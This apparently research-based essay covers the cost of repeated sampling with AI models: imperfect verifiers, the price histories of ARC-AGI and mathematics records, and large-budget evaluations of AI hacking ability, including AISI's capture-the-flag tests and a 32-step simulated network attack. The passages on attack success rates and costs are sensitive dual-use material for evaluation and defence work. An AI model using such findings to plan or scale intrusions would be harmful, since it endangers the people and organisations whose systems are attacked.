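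Coverage can also overstate ability when answers are short. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 10,000 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Guessing may explain part of the increase in coverage on MATH for the tiny Pythia-160M, from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. But it doesn't seem to explain the better models' results. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the small Llama model's correct answers on GSM8K and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them.

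### Picking out the right attempt

Brown and colleagues also tried to choose one answer from each set of attempts without knowing which was right. They used a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, the small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the success rate of the best of the three methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Nearly every problem had a correct answer among the attempts, but these methods missed most of the rare ones. A majority vote always misses a correct answer that appears less often than some wrong one.

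Tests of computer code do better, but they let some wrong programs through. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect of these errors in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (earlier titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). They had models write short programs, used the ordinary tests from two benchmarks as the verifier, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on every program that passed. In one typical failure, a program that should have picked out the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

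The weaker the model, the more of its passing programs were wrong. The reason is clearest if the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

> *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

With *f* at 1%, that share is 96% for a model that succeeds 20% of the time, 50% for one that succeeds 1% of the time, and 9% for one that succeeds 0.1% of the time. The share does not depend on the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

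They also assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even if computation was free. The models produced passing programs for easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where passing programs were more likely to be wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that a verifier had accepted and found that the more attempts a model had needed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong.

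Asking the verifier again doesn't always help, because taking the majority verdict removes random errors but reinforces consistent ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a constructed example in which 60% of wrong answers pass the verifier three times out of four. If the user asks once, 56% of accepted answers are correct. If the user asks many times and takes the majority verdict, these wrong answers are always accepted, and the share of accepted answers that are correct drops to 50%.

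Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling applies to a user who accepts the first answer that passes. It limits an attacker less if they can find out whether the answer really works, because they can keep trying after a false positive, though each one adds to the cost.

Even an imperfect verifier can be very valuable to such a person. Suppose an attempt costs $1, succeeds 1% of the time, and needs a $1,000 trial to confirm. Putting every attempt through a trial costs about $100,000 per success. If a free verifier passes every good attempt and 1% of bad ones, only about two attempts per success need a trial. The total cost per success then falls almost 50-fold, to around $2,100, even though about half the attempts the verifier passes are wrong.

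### Cheap checks and expensive ones

Heavy sampling works best for formal proofs. A proof that the Lean proof checker accepts does establish the formal statement, so false positives are not a concern, and checking takes only computer time. Stroebl and colleagues point out that wrongly rejecting good answers does much less harm than accepting bad ones, because the user can generate more.

Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model check each proof several times and accepts it only if no check finds an error. More checks catch more incorrect proofs but also reject more correct ones.

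Software lies somewhere in between. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on the next. They also ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, and on 35 of 122 problems the tests rejected at least one of them.

Where a check needs a laboratory or an expert, its cost can swamp the cost of the attempt. Return to the model that succeeds 1% of the time at $1 an attempt, and add a $100 check:

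| Model | Cost per success, free checks | Cost per success, $100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% success, $1 an attempt | $100 | $10,100 |
| 1% success, 20 cents an attempt | $20 | $10,020 |
| 20% success, 20 cents an attempt | $1 | $501 |

When checking attempts is expensive, cheaper tokens alone save almost nothing. A higher success rate still cuts the total cost 20-fold, because fewer failed attempts need checking. Falling token prices should therefore do much less to spread dangerous laboratory work than to spread hacking, while better models could help spread both.

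Users also choose how much computation to use on each check. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and discovery, models a verifier that makes fewer errors when it gets more computation. In that model, the user should check each candidate more carefully as genuine discoveries become rarer. The hardest problems therefore tend to require more computation per check as well as more attempts.

### What reasoning models changed

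*Large Language Monkeys* tested models that came before the reasoning models of late 2024. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which might teach a model to solve new problems or might only make it more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) supports the second view. During training, the single-attempt success rate rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but coverage with 256 attempts fell. The model had become more reliable, but it no longer solved some problems that it had previously solved only occasionally.

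*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a different pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model. On the AIME, the trained version stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts tested. Training also let the model solve a wider range of logic puzzles. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the question unresolved.

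On either view, training raises the success rate of a single attempt, so the buyer needs fewer attempts. If the sceptical view is right, heavy sampling also previews what later models can do, because a task that takes 256 attempts today is the kind that further training would make routine.

Repeated attempts still help agents, as long as the verifier is good. *SWE-World* (2026) tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 55.0% of the issues with one attempt. With eight attempts and a verifier trained to predict test results, it solved 68.2%. Two older verifiers reached only 59.4% and 59.6% with eight attempts. The better verifier roughly tripled the gain from the same number of attempts. (Contamination of this benchmark may inflate all of these scores.)

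*SWE-Replay* (2026) reuses parts of earlier attempts instead of starting each one from scratch. This cut the cost of repeated sampling on SWE-bench Verified by up to 17.4% and solved slightly more issues. The saving is modest compared with the yearly fall in the cost of an attempt.

### One long attempt or many short ones

A buyer can also spend the money on a single longer attempt instead of several short ones. If a short attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed about 27% of the time. One attempt three times as long is a better buy only if it succeeds more often than that. Some experiments at equal cost have found the longer attempt better, and others have found repeated short attempts better.

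Splitting the budget into shorter attempts is a bad idea when they end too early to succeed. *SEAR* (2026) compared one two-hour session of an agent programming robots with the best of three 40-minute sessions. Splitting the time lowered the score by 5 to 24 points where the first success usually took more than 40 minutes, but raised it by 1.6 to 2.8 points where the first success usually came sooner.

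For single questions, whether independent or sequential attempts do better depends on what the researchers hold equal. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) compared independent answers with a chain in which the model sees its previous answer and tries again. For the same number of answers, independent attempts did better in maths and programming. Models in a chain explored less. They thought for less time, changed little, and sometimes repeated a wrong answer word for word. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt did not worsen results, so the longer input probably did not cause the gap.

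That comparison ignores the fact that later answers in a chain are shorter and so cost less. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) held the number of tokens equal and found the opposite. On GPQA Diamond, one model scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher when it refined its answer than when it voted among independent ones, though the budgets were small (2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question). Voting did even worse on tasks with many dependent steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a model that voted at each step did much worse than one that used the same number of tokens for reasoning.

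Agents can work for hours and test their own results, so a long session is more likely to produce a better result. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) asked when an agent would do better to start again. They gave four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code. These problems have no final right answer, but software can score every submission.

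Liu and colleagues measured progress on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Among *n* + *m* independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of *n* beats the best of *m* with odds of *n* to *m*. Ten times as many independent attempts therefore add 400 points on any task. An agent that gains less than this from ten times as many tokens would do better to start afresh, while a larger gain means it is making good use of its earlier work.

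Several agents beat this standard early in a session, but all of them had fallen below it by the largest budgets. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions, choosing that number based on when progress slowed. The best of the three beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat the best of ten short sessions by 355 points, equivalent to winning about 89%.

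Other studies also find that long runs stall, though at very different points. In *SWE-Shift* (2026), which changes the code while an agent is working on it, raising the token limit from 4 million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points, and success rates stayed between 7% and 12%. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 71 long tasks and found that the share of models still improving on a task fell from 83% in the first measured interval to 48% in the last. Stopping runs that no longer looked worth continuing saved about a third of the time and lowered scores by only 2% to 3%.

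The newest models seem to make better use of long runs. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 12 or 24 hours to speed up software for training and running AI. In 135 of 150 runs, the model improved its best result in the second half of the run. GPT-6 Astra led overall after a quarter of the time, but Claude Opus 5.5 had overtaken it by the halfway point. The experiment limited hours rather than tokens, so it provides only indirect evidence about cost.

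A buyer can also combine the two approaches by keeping the results of earlier work and discarding the conversation that produced them. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an existing system made its last improvement after 231 million tokens but continued until it had used a billion. The agents kept declaring their work optimal, and each restart returned them to the conversation in which they had decided to stop.

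Zhang and colleagues built a system in which every agent starts with a fresh context and a short summary of what has worked so far. When the task was to speed up code, it matched the best rival's final result with 84% to 93% fewer tokens. Most of the other comparisons used only one run per method, because a single long run can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars. The small group could pay for dozens of these runs, but the individual with $1,000 could afford a few at most.

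## Records first set with heavy sampling, and what they cost later

In December 2024 OpenAI had a new model attempt each puzzle in a well-known reasoning test 1,024 times, at an estimated cost of $4,560 per puzzle. In July 2026 a cheap Chinese model scored slightly higher for two cents a puzzle. Few other records have such a complete price history. Google and OpenAI never published the cost of some of their best-known results in algorithm design and competition mathematics. On open research problems, the cost can still reach six figures.

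### The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 tests whether a solver can learn an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then make the same change to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the best language models' scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

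OpenAI then shared a preview of its reasoning model o3 with ARC Prize. On 100 unpublished puzzles, the preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens. Toby Ord calculated that the larger run produced about 43 million words per puzzle, nearly the length of the Encyclopaedia Britannica (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*). OpenAI did not explain how the system chose its answers from these samples, but ARC Prize guessed that another model had scored them.

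Nobody ever paid $4,560 for one of these puzzles, because OpenAI never put the preview on sale. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the tokens by the price of a different OpenAI model, and it changed that price twice:

| Price per million tokens | Basis | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Implied by ARC Prize's first figures, December 2024 | $20 | $3,400 |
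| $600 | o1-pro's price, March 2025 | $200 | $34,000 |
| $80 | o3-pro's price, December 2025 | $27 | $4,560 |

Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded a cost of $6,677 for o3's six-sample run on 400 public puzzles. ARC Prize now lists the same run at $66,772, ten times as much. At o3-pro's price, the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900. ARC Prize seems to have missed this row when it last updated its table.

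At any of these prices, the extra samples were poor value. At $80 per million tokens, going from six samples to 1,024 added about $453,000 to the cost of the test and solved 12 more puzzles. That is about $38,000 for each extra puzzle, compared with the roughly $5 a puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 53% at its medium setting, and that OpenAI did not offer customers as much computation as the preview had used. At the high setting, the model returned answers for only 37 of the 100 puzzles. For most of 2025, then, OpenAI's customers could not get the preview's score by paying more.

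### From $4,560 to two cents

The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think equalled the preview's 87.5% in November 2025, at a presumed $44 a puzzle. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, released a month later, at 90.5% for $11.64. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents in early 2026, according to an ARC Prize post quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports a score of 89.0% for that model at two cents.

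| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost of 100 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimated) | $456,000 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | $44 (presumed) | $4,400 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | $1,164 |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 | $52 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | $2 |

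If the preview had been on sale, a small group with $100,000 could have paid to run it on 21 puzzles, and an individual with $1,000 could not have paid for even one. Eleven months later, the group could afford the whole test many times over, and the individual could afford single puzzles. A few months after that, the individual could afford the whole test too.

Of the total fall in cost of about 228,000-fold, cheaper tokens account for a factor of about 300 and using fewer tokens for a factor of about 770. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, gives the model's price as 27 cents per million output tokens, so two cents buys at most about 74,000 tokens, not much more than the o3 preview used for one of its 1,024 samples.

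*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* makes a similar point about GPT-5.2 Pro, saying that the 390-fold saving over the o3 preview "likely reflects reduced parallelism rather than algorithmic breakthroughs". Fewer parallel samples probably do explain most of the saving in tokens. But a developer can drop the extra samples and keep the same score only if each attempt has become much better. The o3 preview's score fell by 12 points when it went from 1,024 samples to six.

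The DeepSeek model's tokens are cheap partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. It has the same architecture and price per token as the previous V4 Flash but scores about ten points higher on Artificial Analysis's index, so the improvement must have come from training.

A record set with heavy sampling may therefore become cheap unusually fast, because a better model removes the need for the samples while tokens also get cheaper. The cost of matching the preview's six-sample score fell more slowly than that of its 1,024-sample score, which supports this. With six samples, the preview scored 75.7% for about $27 a puzzle. According to the *Addendum*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% for 49 cents in November 2025. The cost fell 54-fold in 11 months, or about 80-fold a year, close to the 75-fold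 that Emberson and Roodman found for newly reached scores. The cost of the 1,024-sample score fell about 390-fold in a year. This is only one test, and its starting price is an estimate, but the six-sample and 1,024-sample scores come from the same model on the same puzzles.

Better software around a model can also replace expensive search. In 2024 the researcher Jeremy Berman built a system that evolved candidate programs for each puzzle. It scored 53.6% at about $29 a puzzle, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). That paper's pipeline scored 57.5% at 25 cents a puzzle with a general-purpose open-weight model, and a more elaborate version scored 67.25% at 62 cents. The paper credits the software's design, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that design from two years of progress in models, and the systems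 were not all tested under the same rules.

### Did the models learn the test?

Some of the fall in cost may come from training on similar puzzles. The expensive preview had this advantage too, as OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the public training set. ARC Prize thought the released o3 had probably been exposed indirectly to some of the public puzzles. Since then, researchers have published large sets of imitation puzzles that any developer can use.

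Specialised training can make a modest score very cheap to reach. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model with only 150 million parameters that its developers trained on ARC puzzles and imitations of them. It scores 29.5% on the public puzzles at a computed cost of $0.0007 each. That score is far below the o3 preview's, so the result doesn't belong in the same price history. But training on such puzzles could also make a general-purpose model look cheaper than it would be on unfamiliar work.

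Results on the harder ARC-AGI-2 suggest that practice isn't the whole explanation. In 2024, ARC Prize expected the o3 preview to score under 30% on the new version even with heavy sampling. DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scores 61.4% on it for four cents a puzzle. But the two versions use the same format, so practice on one could help with the other.

Models with equal scores on ARC-AGI-1 can also differ widely on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's *Results* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.6 both match the preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Qwen scores 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and Grok scores 67.1%. The cheapest model that matches the preview's score might therefore be much weaker than another model that also matches it.

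### Searching for new algorithms

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms and mathematical constructions. A language model proposes changes to a program, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each new version. The system keeps the best programs and includes them in later prompts, so each attempt can build on earlier ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. The company said that thousands of samples were enough, whereas its earlier system FunSearch had needed millions, but it did not publish a cost in dollars.

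Cheaper systems soon matched some of these results. One of AlphaEvolve's problems was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.634 to 2.635. OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation released the same month, reached about 2.634 in its first published run. In September 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its system ShinkaEvolve had slightly beaten AlphaEvolve's result with only 150 samples. That run would fit the individual's budget if each sample cost less than $6.60.

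TTT-Discover, which a group of academic and industry researchers released in January 2026, keeps training the model during the search so that it improves on the one problem it is working on. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and took about 25,600 samples per problem. They put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem, or a cent or two per sample. TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on an Erdős problem about overlapping sets of numbers and on one of two related inequalities. It fell short on the other inequality and matched the best known result on the circle-packing problem.

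The ShinkaEvolve and TTT-Discover papers don't report matching the matrix result. Both systems succeeded on problems where software can score an answer quickly, and the margins are often tiny. On the Erdős problem, AlphaEvolve's bound was 0.380924 and TTT-Discover's was 0.380876, a difference of about 0.01%.

Prices may not have fallen much in this case, because the original runs may never have been expensive. If AlphaEvolve used 5,000 samples at 10 cents each (both invented figures), the language model would have cost $500 per problem, plus the cost of running the programs. A small group could have paid that in May 2025 but had no access to the system. Open-source versions provided that access within months, which may have mattered more than any change in price.

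### Olympiad mathematics

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an AI system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Neither company said how many samples its system had used or what the run had cost. Within days, the researchers Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported solving the same number with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model already on sale, by having it repeatedly check and revise its own proofs.

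An open-weight model followed in November 2025, when DeepSeek reported a gold-level result for DeepSeekMath-V2. For each problem, its search began with 64 proofs and 64 checks of each proof, or about 4,160 outputs. It could then revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. If each output ran to 10,000 tokens at 50 cents per million tokens (again invented figures), the first round would cost about $21 per problem. A problem that needed all 16 rounds might cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, which the small group could pay.

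In March 2026 Nvidia reported gold-level performance on the same exam for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token. Running it costs very little per token, though a long search could still be expensive. The 2025 problems and their solutions had been online for eight months by then, so training on them could explain some of the improvement.

The cost of the first gold-medal performances at the Olympiad is unknown, so nobody can say how far it has fallen. But a small downloadable model reached gold level about eight months after two companies' unreleased systems did.

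### Open problems in mathematics

Epoch AI has published the costs of both failed and successful attempts at research mathematics. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 conjectures, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, and each attempt ends when it has cost $300 or taken 72 hours.

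Epoch AI ran five models once on every conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, which describes the test, divides $300 by the 3% success rate to get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution.

Most of Astra's attempts actually cost more than the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI metered it at the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. The attempts that ran out of budget had cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but that attempt cost $405, which was over the limit, so it did not count. Counting that result, the run produced three solutions for about $37,000, or a little over $12,000 each.

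Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The total cost was over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. The 14 successful attempts together cost only about $4,600. About 98% of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 attempts at 56 conjectures that Astra never solved.

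Most of the money, then, was spent finding out which problems the model could solve. Someone who already knew that Astra could settle problem 74 would have needed less than $300, well within the individual's budget. Without that knowledge, $1,000 would have paid for one attempt at each of three conjectures picked at random from the list, with about a 9% chance of solving at least one. At $300 an attempt, the small group could have run the model through the whole list almost five times, but it could not have afforded to repeat everything Epoch AI did.

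More attempts might have solved more conjectures, because Epoch AI tried most of the unsolved ones only two to five times. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in three still has about a 30% chance of failing three times in a row. Problems 548 and 571 could easily have gone unsolved.

Formal proofs also add to the cost. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Much of that code rebuilt known mathematics that Lean's library lacked. Finding a correct argument might therefore cost far less than formalising it, but without a formal proof an expert would have to check the argument.

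Prices have fallen only a little since. GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens cost a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra's, so the same work would cost about $176,000 if the newer model used as many tokens. The number of solved problems has risen much faster. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. The page gives no costs for OpenAI's solutions, so they don't add to the price history, but they include at least one conjecture that was still unsolved when Epoch AI's budget for it ran out in the summer.

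### What these histories cannot show

Results like these get a price history mainly because their price fell. A researcher who wants to show how quickly AI gets cheaper will look for an old record that a cheap model has since matched, and ARC-AGI-1 is an obvious choice. If a record stays expensive, there is no second price to report. Suppose ten records start at the same cost, and after a year three are a thousand times cheaper to match while seven haven't changed. Someone who follows only the three will report a thousandfold fall, although the average fall across all ten (the geometric mean) is about eightfold.

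AI companies also targeted the ARC puzzles, competing for high scores and advertising them, and ARC Prize rewarded low costs as well. Nobody runs a public contest to make a harmful task cheaper, so the cost of such a task may depend more on general progress.

The first reported prices are unreliable for a similar reason. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. Quanta Magazine reported that on 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI put their total cost at roughly $2,000 at Sol's rates, without specifying whether that included failed runs. At Astra's prices, the cost would be about $400 per result, close to the $326 average for Epoch AI's successful attempts. This similarity suggests,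 but does not prove, that OpenAI left out the failures. If Epoch AI had published only the cheapest success on each of its five conjectures, its reported cost would have been under $1,600 instead of over $220,000.

Later prices can also be too low, because once a success is announced, others know which problems to try. In thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, one commentator notes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable also proved one of the ten results, in their ordinary chat interfaces, once people knew to ask. Both models already existed when OpenAI announced its results. The proof became cheaper without any change in the models' prices or abilities, because nobody had to pay to search through problems that models can't solve.

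Public rankings can leave out expensive results. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which covers the latest version of the test, shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit would exclude the o3 preview's 1,024-sample run, so someone relying on such a ranking might think a capability was new when users who could pay more had already had it for a year.

Choosing the tasks before anyone knows which will become cheap avoids much of this bias. Bloom picked his 68 conjectures in advance, and Epoch AI reports the failures along with the successes. Repeating the test each year would show how many conjectures become affordable to solve, although Epoch AI would have to exclude those whose solutions had appeared in training data. The set is only a few months old.

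## Tests of dangerous capabilities run on large budgets

Epoch AI spent over $220,000 finding out which of 68 conjectures a model could settle. Testing models for dangerous abilities can cost a similar amount, and the testers have less time. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier warned that thorough tests perhaps cost millions of dollars a year, but that an ability only an expensive test can find today may be cheap for many people to use a year or two later. Testers who run only short, cheap tests may miss such an ability before it becomes widely affordable.

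### How much a tester should spend

Cottier's argument implies a rough rule. To learn what a buyer will be able to do at some future date, a tester should multiply the buyer's budget by the expected fall in cost, and spend that much now. For an individual with $1,000, the rule gives these budgets for each task:

| Fall in cost | To look one year ahead | To look two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | $5,000 | $25,000 |
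| Thirteenfold a year | $13,000 | $169,000 |
| Emberson and Roodman's rate for newly reached scores | $37,000 | $350,000 |

For a small group with $100,000, every figure is a hundred times larger. At the thirteenfold rate, testing today what that group could do in two years would cost almost $17 million for a single task.

These rates come from benchmark scores, and the cost of dangerous tasks may fall faster or more slowly. If today's model never succeeds at a task, testing it on any budget won't reveal whether next year's model can do it for $10. An expensive test therefore gives a minimum estimate of what future models will be able to do cheaply.

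Cheap runs are still worth reporting. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that results at high budgets show what well-funded attackers could do, while results at low budgets show what everyone else could do. Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has published some of the most detailed results on how dangerous abilities change with spending.

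### Hacking tests with more tokens

Many of AISI's tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Software can immediately confirm whether the model has succeeded. Testers usually cap the tokens a model may use on each attempt. On some of their private tests, AISI raised its cap to 50 million tokens and the security company Irregular raised its limit to 1,000 turns.

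According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token cap rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling.

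A higher success rate doesn't always lower the cost per success. If every attempt used its full budget, the model in that example would need 40 million tokens per success at the lower cap and 167 million at the higher one, though the second figure is too high because successful attempts stop early. On difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first falls as the cap rises, then climbs again as more money goes to attempts that went wrong early.

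Even the long attempts were cheap. At the cap of 50 million tokens, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from under $1 on easy challenges to nearly $100 on a few hard ones. An individual with $1,000 could pay for about a hundred of AISI's runs, so even tests with these large budgets only measured what individuals could already afford. Tests at the usual caps measured less than that. By the rule above, a test that looks one year ahead at the thirteenfold rate would need about 1,300 such runs per task.

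AISI also tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks the model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14. The horizon at the lower cap had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so paying for 20 times as many tokens gave a preview of roughly a year of progress, much as Cottier's argument predicts.

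The 14-hour figure is very rough. AISI's longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May 2026 AISI thought success rates without the lower cap were too high to calculate a horizon. It keeps the cap so that it can compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do.

The understatement is worst for long tasks. AISI found that tasks that take a person ten times as long need roughly five to ten times as many tokens, even in the successful run that uses the fewest. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. It also understates newer models' abilities more. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and by succeeding more reliably, and that both gains were largest on hard tasks in the hacking tests.

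### Where extra tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues compared seven benchmarks to see how widely this pattern holds. On the hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On FrontierMath, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by an average of 12 percentage points. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that a grader scores against doctors' criteria, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points.

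AISI suspects that more computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. Results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many fields, offer some support for this. A larger budget added 15.5 points when the models got automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they didn't.

The benefit of spending also differs between attack and defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) measured performance on both against cost. On Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, success climbed steadily with the money spent on each challenge. When models had to investigate an attack by searching security records, the strongest came close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. But defenders can also search their own software for flaws before an attack, and a larger budget would probably help them there, as it does attackers.

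### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

Real attacks involve many steps across several computers. To test AI models on this kind of attack, AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each attempt has a budget of 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete run, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations, finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3 of 10.

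No model had finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens when AISI reviewed its results in July. A test capped at 10 million would have wrongly indicated that no model could do it.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the two versions of Mythos Preview may differ less than they seem to. AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier version never completed it, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

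Whether a larger budget would help depends on the model. AISI said in April that the first version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer version levelled off before the cap, at a high average number of steps. They found that Sonnet 4.5, a much weaker model, also levelled off, probably because it had reached the limit of its ability.

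### The price of a successful attack

Estimates of the cost of one Mythos Preview attempt differ by a factor of about 30. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) put it at $12,500, or $125,000 for all ten. The $12,500 figure is the price of 100 million tokens at $125 per million, the model's list price for output.

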